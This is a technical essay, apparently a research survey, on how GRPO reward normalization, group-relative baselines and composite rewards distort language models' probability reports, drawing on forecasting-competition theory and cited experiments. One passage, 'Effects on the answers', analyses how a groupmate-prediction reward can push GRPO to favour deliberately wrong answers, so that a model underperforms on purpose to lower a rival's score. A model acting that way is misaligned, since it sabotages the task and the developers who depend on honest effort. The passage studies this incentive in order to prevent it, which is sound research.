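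Rewarding one randomly chosen term instead of the sum doesn't correct a distortion within that term. Suppose the program flips a coin to decide whether to reward correctness or the Brier score, then takes the square root of 1 plus that reward. At p = 0.5, the best report rises from 0.41 to 0.5 because the two rewards are never added together. At p = 0.7, it rises only from 0.58 to 0.65 because the square root still distorts the Brier score.

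Hossain and Okui (2013) deal with curved utility with a binarized scoring rule, in which a better score brings a higher probability of winning a fixed prize. A person's utility then takes only two values, one for winning and one for losing, so expected utility rises linearly with the probability of winning. Maximizing it means maximizing the expected score, whatever the person's attitude to risk. In their experiments, reports under this rule were closer to the true probabilities than reports under the ordinary Brier score.

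Later evidence is less favourable. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that telling subjects about the rule's incentives made false reports more common, and that these reports shifted toward the middle of the scale. When subjects chose directly among the payment options that the rule offers, most didn't pick the theoretically best one, so a rule that makes honesty optimal can still elicit false reports from people who misunderstand it.

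That objection concerns how people respond to a description of incentives, whereas a policy-gradient update uses the rewards themselves. In training, a lottery adds noise. With λ = k = 1, the program could give a reward of 1 with probability (1 + R)/2 and 0 otherwise, instead of giving (1 + R)/2 directly. For an honest report at p = 0.7, this raises the variance of a single reward from 0.10 to 0.19. For an answer with no chance of being correct and an honest report of 0, it raises the variance from 0 to 0.25. A developer who controls the code can get the same protection without the noise by leaving out the curved function.

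## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Weather forecasters often measure their improvement over a simple reference, such as always giving the long-run frequency of rain. A skill score divides that improvement by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can likewise make a proper score improper.

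For a single day, the Brier skill score is 1 − (q − c)²/(r − c)², where r is the reference forecast. If r = 0.2, the divisor is 0.64 on a rainy day and 0.04 on a dry one. Errors on dry days therefore count 16 times as much as errors on rainy days, and a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.5 maximizes their expected score by reporting about 0.06.

The problem nearly disappears when one divisor covers many days. If the forecaster divides the total for 100 typical days by the reference's total, a single rainy day changes the divisor by only about 4 percent, and the best report returns to about 0.49. Gneiting and Raftery credit Allan Murphy with showing in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. The incentive to misreport arises because the divisor depends on the outcome being forecast. In GRPO, how much it does so depends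 on whether the samples in a group share one outcome or each have their own.

### One event, many reports

Suppose a model makes G separate forecasts of one event, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. All G forecasts then have the same outcome c.

Subtracting the group's mean reward does no harm. Each sample's own reward makes up 1/G of the mean, so

R_i − mean = (1 − 1/G) × (R_i − mean of the other rewards).

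The bracketed term on the right is RLOO's advantage, so the average step points in the same direction as the true gradient but is only 1 − 1/G times as long, or 0.75 times for a group of four. Bereket and Leskovec prove this for two outcomes, and Ye and colleagues prove it for any number.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the direction. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event happens and σ₀ the standard deviation if it doesn't. In a large group, the update then treats the two outcomes as if they had weights 1/σ₁ and 1/σ₀, and the formula for outcome weights gives

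target odds = [p/(1 − p)] × [σ₀/σ₁].

When p = 0.7, a report of 0.9 earns 0.08 more under the Brier score than a report of 0.7 if the event happens and 0.32 less if it doesn't, so on average it earns 0.04 less. With two samples, the division keeps only the sign of the difference in rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes. The higher-scoring report gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the difference. This removes the extra penalty for overconfidence, so the report of 0.9, which scores higher 70 percent of the time, gets an average advantage of +0.4.

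### Why the reports run to the extremes

Bereket and Leskovec derived the two weights and simulated their effect. The slope formulas for proper scores allow a more general calculation, which neither their paper nor *ALPHABET* contains.

Suppose the reports cluster near q with a small standard deviation s. The reward changes with the report at the rate (1 − q)w(q) if the event happens and −q w(q) if it doesn't. The standard deviations are therefore about

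σ₁ = s(1 − q)w(q) and σ₀ = s q w(q).

Their ratio is q/(1 − q), because s and the curvature w(q) cancel. This gives

target odds = [p/(1 − p)] × [q/(1 − q)].

The table starts with honest reports, so q = p.

| True chance and current report | Target after division |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 |

The target moves as the reports move. When p = 0.7 and the reports reach 0.84, the target becomes 0.93, and when they reach 0.93, it becomes 0.97. The target odds are always higher than the odds of the current report by the factor p/(1 − p), so the reports can't settle anywhere short of certainty. Reports that start too low rise past the honest value. When they are near 0.3, the target is 0.5, but it keeps rising as they approach it.

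The reason is that the division turns the proper score into something like the linear rule. For clustered reports, the advantage is (q_i − mean report)/s if the event happens and the negative of that if it doesn't. The average is

(2p − 1)(q_i − mean report)/s,

which favours the highest report whenever p is above one half. The same calculation applies to every smooth, strictly proper score with positive curvature. Bereket and Leskovec saw the same pattern with the Brier score as with the log score and conjectured that it was general. For tightly clustered reports, the cancellation of w(q) shows that it is.

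Reports that vary more widely produce a weaker tilt. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 1, σ₀ and σ₁ are equal by symmetry and the target is p. Bereket and Leskovec also simulated a broad distribution that peaks near 0.7. Under the Brier score, its ratio σ₀/σ₁ is about 1.6, which puts the target at 0.79 when p = 0.7. Training can therefore improve the reports at first, then make them worse as they cluster near the true probability.

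The small constant that implementations add to the divisor offers little protection. For Brier rewards and reports near 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.05, σ₁ is about 0.03 and σ₀ about 0.07. Ye and colleagues used a constant of 0.000001, which changes neither noticeably. A constant of 1 would bring the target down to 0.71, but only by making the divisor almost the same for both outcomes.

### Experiments with two outcomes

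Bereket and Leskovec trained with and without the division in the simulation and the gene task they used to test clipping. Accuracy here is the share of reports on the correct side of one half.

| Experiment | Division | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Yes | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% |
| Simulation | No | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Gene task | Yes | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Gene task | No | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |

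In the simulation, the model trained with the division learned to report the lowest available probability, 0.01, for categories with p below one half, and the highest, 0.99, for the rest. The measured calibration error of 0.239 confirms this, because it equals 0.99 − 0.751, the error when every report is 0.01 or 0.99 and 75.1 percent are on the correct side. AUROC fell because a category with a 55 percent chance now got the same report as one with a 95 percent chance. Accuracy didn't change, since moving a report from 0.7 to 0.99 leaves it on the same side of one half.

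In the gene task, reports of only 1 and 99 percent would have given an error of about 0.32, so the error of 0.292 suggests that most reports were close to those limits. This happened even with groups of only four samples and a small KL penalty. But Bereket and Leskovec evaluated every algorithm at the same late checkpoint, which they chose because the other three did best there. In the run with the division, the reward on validation questions had begun to fall much earlier. Stopping when that reward peaked would have given a better-calibrated model than the table shows, but a developer would have to track a proper score, not just accuracy, to know when to stop.

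### Events with several outcomes

Ye and colleagues extend the result to events with any number of outcomes. If σ_k is the standard deviation of the rewards when outcome k occurs, the target probability of k is proportional to its true probability divided by the sum of σ_k and the small constant. The target matches the true probabilities only if every σ_k is the same. Their proof takes the limit of a large group and holds the current policy fixed, so it shows the direction of the next training step but not where training ends.

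With more than two outcomes, the distortion can take forms other than overconfidence. Ye and colleagues prove that if the likelier outcomes have the smaller standard deviations, the target is at least as sharp as the true distribution. Otherwise, the target can be flatter, or it can shift probability from one outcome to another.

For example, suppose outcomes A, B and C have chances of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The sampled reports are close to these values and differ mainly in how they split the probability between B and C. If A occurs, the Brier rewards vary little because the reports give A similar probabilities. The division magnifies those small differences, and the targets become about 0.23, 0.60 and 0.16, which more than doubles the probability of A.

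To test the effect, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search news articles and forecast events. They ran one pair of training runs with the Brier score and another with the log score. The runs in each pair differed only in whether they divided by the group's standard deviation. The scores below are for 3,188 forecasts after 39 steps. The Brier score sums the squared error over all outcomes, and unusable forecasts receive the worst possible score.

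| Training reward | Division | Unusable forecasts | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 121 | −0.763 | −2.005 |
| Brier | No | 3 | −0.673 | −1.515 |
| Log | Yes | 10 | −0.779 | −2.127 |
| Log | No | 13 | −0.687 | −1.542 |

The untrained model had a Brier score of −0.731 on the same benchmark, so training with the division made its forecasts worse in both runs. Giving every option the same probability would have scored −0.771, slightly better than the model trained on the log score with the division.

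Unusable forecasts account for part of the gap in the Brier-trained pair, so that gap overstates the damage to the probabilities. Leaving those forecasts out reduces the gap from 0.09 to about 0.04. In the log-trained pair, the number of unusable forecasts was similar, and the gap stays at about 0.09.

Ye and colleagues also split the Brier score into parts using Murphy's decomposition. Reliability measures how far the reports are from the observed frequencies, and resolution measures how well they separate cases with different frequencies. Most of the worsening was in reliability. The runs with the division gave more confident forecasts, but the accuracy of the top choice didn't differ significantly in either pair.

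The theorem doesn't describe these runs exactly. It assumes that all samples in a group have the same evidence, but each sample did its own searches and may have found different articles. The groups also had only 16 samples. The experiment is still good evidence that the division harms forecasts of shared events in realistic training, because both pairs of runs differ in the same direction.

Calibration can fail for other reasons. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained models to estimate a team's chance of winning during an American football game. Rewarding forecasts by the actual result failed. They attribute the failure to the noise in a single outcome and to updates that corrupted the model's written reasoning. The corrupted reasoning is a separate problem from the noise, which can slow training but shouldn't by itself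 bias reports. Bereket and Leskovec's models learned well from single outcomes when rewards weren't divided by the group's standard deviation.

Singh and colleagues replaced the game's result with the share of past games won from similar positions and did not apply the update to the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model that predicted without written reasoning then matched the betting market's calibration. If the reward is the squared distance between the forecast and this share, dividing by the standard deviation shouldn't bias the target, because the divisor no longer depends on who won. Bereket and Leskovec note the drawback that a developer needs reliable probability estimates before training starts.

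### Separate answers in a large group

The composite reward usually applies to samples that each have their own answer, some right and some wrong. If a prompt has a success rate of p and the group is large, the fraction of right answers in each group will be close to p. The group's standard deviation is then nearly constant for that prompt, whether or not any particular sample is right.

The update for the prompt is therefore the true gradient divided by a constant. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) derive this for the correctness reward in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, and the same argument applies to the composite reward. The division doesn't change the best report or the best answer for a given prompt, but it does change how much each prompt counts relative to the others.

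The table gives the standard deviation and its reciprocal, which is the weight. The composite uses λ = k = 1 and the Brier score, and every sample reports p.

| Success rate p | Standard deviation, correctness only | Weight | Standard deviation, composite | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.06 | 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.54 | 1.9 |

The extra weight on hard prompts can offset the composite's weaker incentive to improve the answer. At p = 0.1, that incentive is a fifth of the correctness reward's, but the composite's standard deviation is also a fifth as large, so the two rewards give the same incentive after the division. This holds at every p, as long as the reports are honest and the same for all samples of a prompt. The division could therefore help with the weak incentive for effort that Chandak and colleagues encountered. But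 it can't change which responses earn more, so an overconfident guess that earns less on average than "Unknown" still earns less after the division.

Reweighting can also bias reports when the model can't tell prompts apart. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.5, and the model gives one report for all of them. The honest report is 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the prompts with a success rate of 0.9 1.67 times as much weight as the others, so training pushes the report toward 0.75. With success rates of 0.1 and 0.5, the target falls from 0.3 to 0.25. These errors are modest, and they don't compound because the relative weights depend on the success rates and not on the report.

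### Separate answers in a small group

Groups of 8 or 16 are much more common than groups large enough for this argument to hold exactly. In a small group, individual outcomes can change the divisor a lot.

Dividing by the standard deviation has its largest effect in groups where every answer is right. Suppose eight right answers have reports spread evenly from 0.88 to 0.92. Under the equal-weight Brier reward, their rewards differ by at most 0.008, so without the division the advantages would be at most about 0.004 in size. The division raises that maximum to about 1.5. In a group with four right and four wrong answers and identical reports, the advantages are +1 and −1, so a small difference in confidence can produce a larger advantage than being right does.

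When every answer in a group is right, the highest report always gets the largest advantage, and when every answer is wrong, the lowest report does. These effects would balance if both kinds of group were equally common. But when each answer has probability p = 0.9 of being right, and the group has eight independent samples, every answer is right in 43 percent of groups and wrong in only one group in 100 million. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore pushes reports toward 1 on easy prompts like these and toward 0 on prompts with p = 0.1.

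Groups with a single wrong answer do little to correct this. If the seven right answers have equal rewards, the wrong one gets an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, whatever its report. Without the division, and with the right answers reporting 0.9, its advantage would be −0.87 at a report of 0.05 and −1.66 at a report of 0.95. The division therefore removes the extra penalty for confidence when only one answer is wrong. At p = 0.9, 38 percent of groups have exactly one wrong answer.

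Larger groups reduce the problem but don't solve it for very easy prompts. With 64 samples, all answers are right in about 0.1 percent of groups when p = 0.9, but in 53 percent when p = 0.99. The problem also gets worse if training makes the model give the same answer every time. All samples in a group are then right or wrong together, as in forecasting, and reports can become extreme in the same way. If the reports in such a group are also identical, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

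The experiments in the two studies above do not directly test these calculations, because all samples in their groups forecast the same event. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from models that recommend films and books. It proves that with eight samples and rewards of 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation stays within a factor of 1.51 of dividing by a constant, except in groups where all rewards are equal. With fractional rewards, the division can magnify small differences many times. Adding a score to the correctness reward produces fractional rewards of this kind.

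In one of Li and colleagues' runs with fractional rewards, on Llama-3.2-3B, training diverged after about 850 steps. But with a control on list length, the same kind of reward worked on Qwen3.5-2B, and dividing by the standard deviation even improved the results. They therefore regard their bound as a worst case.

### Discarding unanimous groups

A developer might try to avoid the problem by discarding groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains that the training method DAPO discards groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of zero. Under a correctness reward, those are exactly the groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Under a composite reward, such a group has a positive standard deviation if its reports vary, so the developer would have to filter on correctness directly.

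Such a filter also introduces a bias. With p = 0.9 and eight samples, it discards 43 percent of groups, nearly all of them groups in which every answer is right. Only 82 percent of the answers in the remaining groups are right, so if the update subtracts the mean without dividing, it trains the model to report 0.82 instead of 0.9. At p = 0.1, the model learns to report 0.18. Reports end up too low on easy prompts and too high on hard ones, the opposite of what the division does.

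In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse the same selection effect for correctness rewards. Among the groups that remain, the average success rate is closer to one half than the true rate is. Right answers to hard prompts therefore get too little credit, and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. They prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

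### Reasons to keep the division

Ge and colleagues give the best argument for dividing by the standard deviation. They show that, for a correctness reward, the variance of a prompt's rewards limits how sharply the objective curves as the model's parameters change. An optimizer can safely take larger steps where the curvature is low, and dividing by the standard deviation automatically makes the steps larger there. They prove that this gives a better bound on the speed of training when the average standard deviation is below 0.4. The proof assumes a simplified model, exact gradients, one correct answer per question, and no interference between prompts.

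Their experiments on mathematics problems partly support the theory. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation worked better than not dividing or using the same divisor for all prompts. The gain appeared in the middle of training, when the prompts' variances differed most. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the methods were statistically indistinguishable. The experiments show that the division can help models learn to answer correctly. They don't show that it is safe for probability reports, because all the runs used rewards of 0 or 1.

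Most studies that train models to report probabilities have dropped the division, including those of Damani, Tan, Chandak and their colleagues. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) dropped it to keep the updates proportional to the Brier score. *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which trains models on questions without an answer key, also subtracts only the mean. The good results of these studies show that models can learn without the division, but finding out what the division does requires a comparison like those of Bereket and Leskovec or Ye and colleagues.

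A developer who wants to keep the rewards on a standard scale can divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the batch contains hundreds of prompts, no single outcome changes the divisor much, so the target stays close to p even when the samples for each prompt share an outcome. However, the batch-wide divisor doesn't adjust the step size to each prompt, so it loses the advantage that Ge and colleagues found in their smaller model.

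## Rewards that depend on how the other samples did

In GRPO, the update for each response depends on how it scored relative to the rest of its group. Researchers first studied this kind of comparison among human forecasters, where an organizer may want to reward the better ones without paying out more than a fixed sum.

### Paying the difference from the others' average

Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying each forecaster their own score minus the average score of the others. These payments always sum to zero. They also keep the honest report optimal, because a forecaster's report doesn't affect the average that is subtracted. This is true even if the others know more about the event, in which case their scores may be correlated with the outcome.

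Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, extended the idea to forecasters who bet different amounts. If forecaster i bets m_i and the bets total M, forecaster i gets back

m_i × (1 + S_i − Σ m_j S_j / M),

where S_i is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (q − c)². The sum includes forecaster i's own score, so that score counts with weight 1 − m_i/M, which is positive as long as someone else also bets. Suppose three people each bet 1 and report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. If the event happens, they get back 1.13, 0.98 and 0.89. If it doesn't, they get back 0.66, 1.11 and 1.22.

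Lambert and colleagues prove that, for equal bets, subtracting the average of the other forecasters' scores from each forecaster's own is essentially the only smooth scheme that rewards honesty, treats everyone alike, balances its budget and never raises one forecaster's expected payment when another's expected payment rises. RLOO computes its advantage with the same formula when the reward is a score.

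Dividing by the total score instead of subtracting the average removes the incentive to report honestly, because the total depends on the outcome. This remains true with many players, although Lambert and colleagues suggest that the method is then approximately truthful because each player has little influence on the total. Suppose a large crowd reports 0.9. The average score is 0.99 if the event happens and 0.19 if it doesn't, so a forecaster's score counts about five times as much when it doesn't. By the formula for outcome weights, a forecaster who also believes the probability is 0.9 does best to report 0.63.

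Multiplying a score by something that depends on the others' reports has a similar effect. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with one expert and three less reliable forecasters, where the multiplier averages 0.60 if the event happens and 0.45 if it doesn't. An expert who believes the event has a probability of 0.8 does best to report 0.84. This happens because the others have information about the event, so their reports tend to be higher when it happens. If one treats those reports as fixed numbers, the scheme wrongly appears to reward honest reports.

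A forecaster can earn an above-average payment without knowing anything about the event. Chen, Devanur and colleagues, in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, point out that the scheme of Lambert and colleagues allows a guaranteed profit when participants disagree. For example, if two people report 0.2 and 0.8, a third who reports 0.5 gets back 1.06 on a bet of 1 whatever happens. The honest report still has the highest expected payment.

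### Paying only the winner

Most forecasting competitions give the prize to whoever has the highest score. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. These forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities toward 0 or 1, which can make well-calibrated people look overconfident.

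Witkowski and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasters. The first believes an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, and the second believes it has a 90 percent chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so by their own estimate they have a 20 percent chance of winning. Reporting more than 90 percent would raise that to 80 percent, because they would then win if the event happens.

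Even a small prize can cause this exaggeration. Suppose the first forecaster receives k times the Brier score plus a bonus B for winning. Moving from 0.8 to just above 0.9 lowers the expected score by about 0.01k and raises the expected bonus by 0.6B. Exaggerating therefore raises the expected total reward whenever B is more than about k/60.

The winner of a 2017 contest on the competition site Kaggle did this when predicting American college basketball games. He explained that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

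The same problem arises if a developer samples several responses and trains only on the one with the highest reward. Under the equal-weight Brier reward, if any answer in the group is right, the selected response is the right answer with the highest reported probability. When each of eight independent answers has a 0.3 chance of being right, 94 percent of groups contain at least one right answer. Training on the selected responses then pushes reported probabilities up in those groups, although 70 percent of all answers are wrong.

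### Prizes by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for choosing the winner can make honesty strictly optimal. A contest on a given number of yes-or-no events has finitely many possible results but infinitely many possible reports. Some pairs of different reports must therefore win in exactly the same cases, and a forecaster who believes one of them has no reason to prefer it to the other.

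Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (S_i − average score of the others).

These probabilities are never negative and sum to 1. Each forecaster's chance of winning rises in proportion to their own score, as under the binarized scoring rule, so reporting honestly gives them the best chance of winning. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster expects to win with probability 0.505 by reporting honestly and 0.494 by reporting 0.95.

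The lottery often doesn't select the most accurate forecaster, since with n forecasters even a perfect one has at most a 2/n chance of winning. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no honest mechanism selects the more accurate forecaster more often than this lottery does. For many independent events, they hold a lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 1 as the number of events grows, and honesty remains optimal if forecasters can't learn anything about one event from the others.

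*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that standard online-learning algorithms can also select the winner. These algorithms are approximately truthful, and the number of events they need to find a forecaster within ε of the best among n forecasters grows only as log(n)/ε².

A training program can reward each response with its probability of winning the lottery, instead of giving the whole prize to one response. This avoids the noise of the draw. The reward is again the RLOO advantage, apart from a constant and a scale factor.

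### When a reward depends on groupmates

Subtracting the group mean is harmless as long as each response's reward depends only on that response. But some rewards depend on the whole group, such as a bonus for an answer that differs from the others. A response then affects the other responses' rewards, which are included in the baseline.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* works out the consequences for rewards that treat all groupmates alike. Let own(y) be the average reward that response y earns, and let ext(y) be the average total that its K − 1 groupmates earn when y is in the group. The average update then favours responses with a high value of

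own(y) + α ext(y).

For the update to increase the group's total reward, α has to be 1. A baseline from outside the group gives α = 0, so the update ignores a response's effect on the other responses' rewards. For RLOO, and for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, α is −1/(K − 1).

The negative value follows from the advantage, where RLOO subtracts 1/(K − 1) times the sum of the groupmates' rewards. The average of that sum, given y, is ext(y). For ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same for every y and cancels out. When ext(y) varies with y, the update favours responses that lower their groupmates' rewards, as in a tournament where one player's gain is another's loss.

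With K = 2, a diversity bonus can have no effect on GRPO training. Suppose a response's reward is its quality times 1 + 2d, where d is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they are the same. Two different answers of quality 0.8 each earn 2.4, while two copies of one such answer each earn 0.8. Rewards are equal within each pair, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of 0 and training does not favor the first pair over the second. When the qualities differ, the bonus only magnifies the advantage of the better answer.

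The paper tests the theory on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Qwen3.5-9B had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, so that its answers over many samples would match the country's shares. The reward was twice the country's share for the chosen answer, minus the fraction of groupmates that gave the same answer. Averaged over samples, this equals a constant minus the squared distance between the model's answer frequencies and the country's shares, so it works like a Brier score with the answer frequencies as the report.

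With two samples, the penalty for giving the same answer is equal for both and cancels, leaving only the share of the country that chose each answer. GRPO therefore favours the majority answer. The table shows where each method should settle, according to the paper's formula, on a question that splits a country 60–40. It also shows the squared error measured on 510 unseen questions after 200 training steps. The untrained model's error was 0.20.

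| Update | α | Predicted share for the 60 percent answer | Measured squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, K = 2 | −1 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| GRPO, K = 4 | −1/3 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | −1/7 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Baseline from outside the group | 0 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Corrected estimator, K = 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

With GRPO at K = 2, at least 90 percent of the model's samples gave the same answer on 97 percent of the test items. Dividing by the standard deviation made no real difference. Larger groups help at first, but they only bring α closer to 0, and α = 0 still doesn't make the answers match the country's shares.

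The corrected estimator, called Team-GRPO, gives each response an advantage of K times the change it causes in the group's mean reward. In symbols, the advantage is

R(group) − [K/(K − 1)] × R(group without the response),

where R is the total reward, recomputed for the smaller group. The second term doesn't depend on the response, so it is a harmless baseline. For rewards that compare pairs of answers, the recalculation needs no extra calls to a model. With only two samples, the smaller group contains a single response and has no pairs to compare, so the method estimates the second term from the remaining response and the rest of the batch.

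A developer may instead want to credit each response only for its own reward, with α = 0. The paper also gives an estimator for this case, which recomputes each groupmate's reward as if the response were absent and subtracts the average of those rewards.

### The group's average correctness as a target

A single right or wrong answer is a noisy target for a probability report, so Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use the fraction of right answers in a group of K, written c̄ here. They prove that, for a fixed question, the variance of c̄ is 1/K times that of a single outcome. The calculations below for squared error, unequal chances and effects on the answers are not in their paper or in the work on tournaments.

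Suppose the reward for a report is −(q − c̄)², and each of the K answers independently has chance p of being right. The expected reward is

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p)/K,

so the honest report is still best and misreporting costs as much as under the Brier score. With p = 0.7 and K = 8, the standard deviation of the target falls from 0.46 to 0.16.

This reduction depends on the answers to one question varying independently. Suppose a model always answers some questions correctly and always answers the rest incorrectly, in a 70 to 30 split, and can't tell the two kinds apart. Every group average is then 0 or 1. The best report is still 0.7, but the target is as noisy as a single outcome. Since training for correctness tends to make a model repeat the same answer, the benefit of averaging may shrink as training goes on.

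The group average also hides differences between answers to the same question. Suppose a model gives answer A in half its samples and answer B in the other half, and on similar questions A is right 60 percent of the time and B is right 30 percent. The table shows the best report under squared error for four targets in a group of eight samples.

| Target | Best report with A | Best report with B |
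|---|---|---|
| The response's own outcome | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Average of the other seven outcomes | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average of all eight outcomes | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Equal mix of own outcome and average of all eight | 0.53 | 0.37 |

Let p_i be the chance that a response's own answer is correct, and p̄ the average chance for the prompt. Including the response's own outcome in the average moves the best report from p̄ to p̄ + (p_i − p̄)/K, which keeps only 1/K of the difference between A and B. Reporting 0.45 for both answers is calibrated on average, but it lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0225 and gives a user no way to tell which answer is better.

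Whether this matters depends on how people use the report. The group average estimates how often the model gets this kind of question right, which is useful for deciding whether to send the question to a larger model, as in the routing experiment of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues. A user who has already received one answer needs to know the probability that this particular answer is right.

Ma and colleagues penalize the absolute error between the reported probability and a mix of the group average and the response's own outcome, so the best report is a median. The median of a group average is less extreme than that of a single outcome. For eight independent answers with p = 0.7, it is 0.75 instead of 1, and the best report reaches 1 only when p is above about 0.92. But if the model gives the same answer every time, the median is still 0 or 1.

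They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems in groups of eight. The first two columns of results are averages over five test sets, of which MATH-500 is the easiest and AIME 2025 is the hardest.

| Target | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, MATH-500 | ECE, AIME 2025 | AUROC, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own outcome only | 58.7% | 0.138 | 0.068 | 0.141 | 0.72 |
| Group average only | 60.5% | 0.209 | 0.038 | 0.433 | 0.84 |
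| Mix of both | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.049 | 0.130 | 0.95 |

The group average alone gave the best calibration on the easy problems and by far the worst on the hard ones, where the model was very overconfident. The calculation above predicts poorer separation between answers to one question, not overconfidence, so the overconfidence probably has another cause. The reports may have carried over badly to problems harder than those in training. The comparison also isn't a clean test of squared error, because all three versions used absolute error and divided by the group's standard deviation. The mix did well on every measure, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems.

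### Effects on the answers

A sample's report never affects the rewards of the other samples in its group, so the tournament effect doesn't change the best report for a fixed answer. But with a group target, whether an answer is right affects the other samples' scores, and this can change which answers GRPO favours.

Take two responses, each with a reward of λ times its own correctness plus k times a Brier score for predicting whether the other answer is right. A response's own score then doesn't depend on its own answer, so it seems to leave no reason for deliberate failure. But GRPO subtracts the groupmate's reward, which is lower when the groupmate's prediction is wrong. If the groupmate reports q₂, being right instead of wrong changes the difference between the two rewards by

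λ + k(1 − 2q₂).

With λ = k = 1 and q₂ = 0.9, the gain from being right is only 0.2, compared with 1 without the score. With k = 2, the gain is −0.6, so GRPO favours wrong answers because they make the confident groupmate score badly.

The effect is weaker in larger groups. Suppose a group has eight responses and λ = k = 1. Each response predicts the average outcome of the other seven, half the answers are right, and every report is 0.95. The gain from being right is then about 0.87.

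Including each response's own outcome in the average makes the target the same for the whole group. If all the reports are equal, all the scores are too, and subtracting the mean removes them completely. If the reports differ, the gain from being right is

λ + 2k(q_i − average report of the others)/K.

This can't be negative if λ/k is at least 2/K, so in a group of eight, a correctness weight of k/4 is enough. A response that reports a lower probability than its groupmates still gains slightly less from being right than one that reports a higher probability.

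Team-GRPO would not be a good remedy here, because it rewards a response for improving the other scores in its group, and a response can do that by making the group's results easier to predict. The estimator with α = 0 avoids both problems. Ma and colleagues also avoid them, by applying the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. Those tokens come after the answer, so the answer's effect on the other scores can't influence which answer the model learns to give.

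## Treating the terms separately: normalizing each reward and splitting the response

A composite reward combines correctness and the score for the probability report into one number per response before the update. A developer can instead normalize each reward before adding them, or apply each reward only to its own part of the response. Separate normalization can bring back the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose at weights that would otherwise be safe. Splitting the response removes that incentive at any weights, provided that the report comes after the answer.

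### Normalizing each reward before adding

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a loss of information in GRPO. Suppose a program gives each response one point for a right answer and one for correct formatting. In a group of two responses, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in their total rewards, so beating the other response on both checks counts no more than beating it on one.

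Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), has three steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
3. Normalize these sums across the whole batch, so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

A response that beats its partner on both checks now gets twice the advantage of one that wins on a single check.

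Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calling and mathematics. The tool-calling tasks rewarded correct calls and correct format, and the mathematics tasks rewarded right answers and staying under 4,000 tokens. The AIME rows below show accuracy on competition problems.

| Task and model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
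| Tool calling, correct format, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

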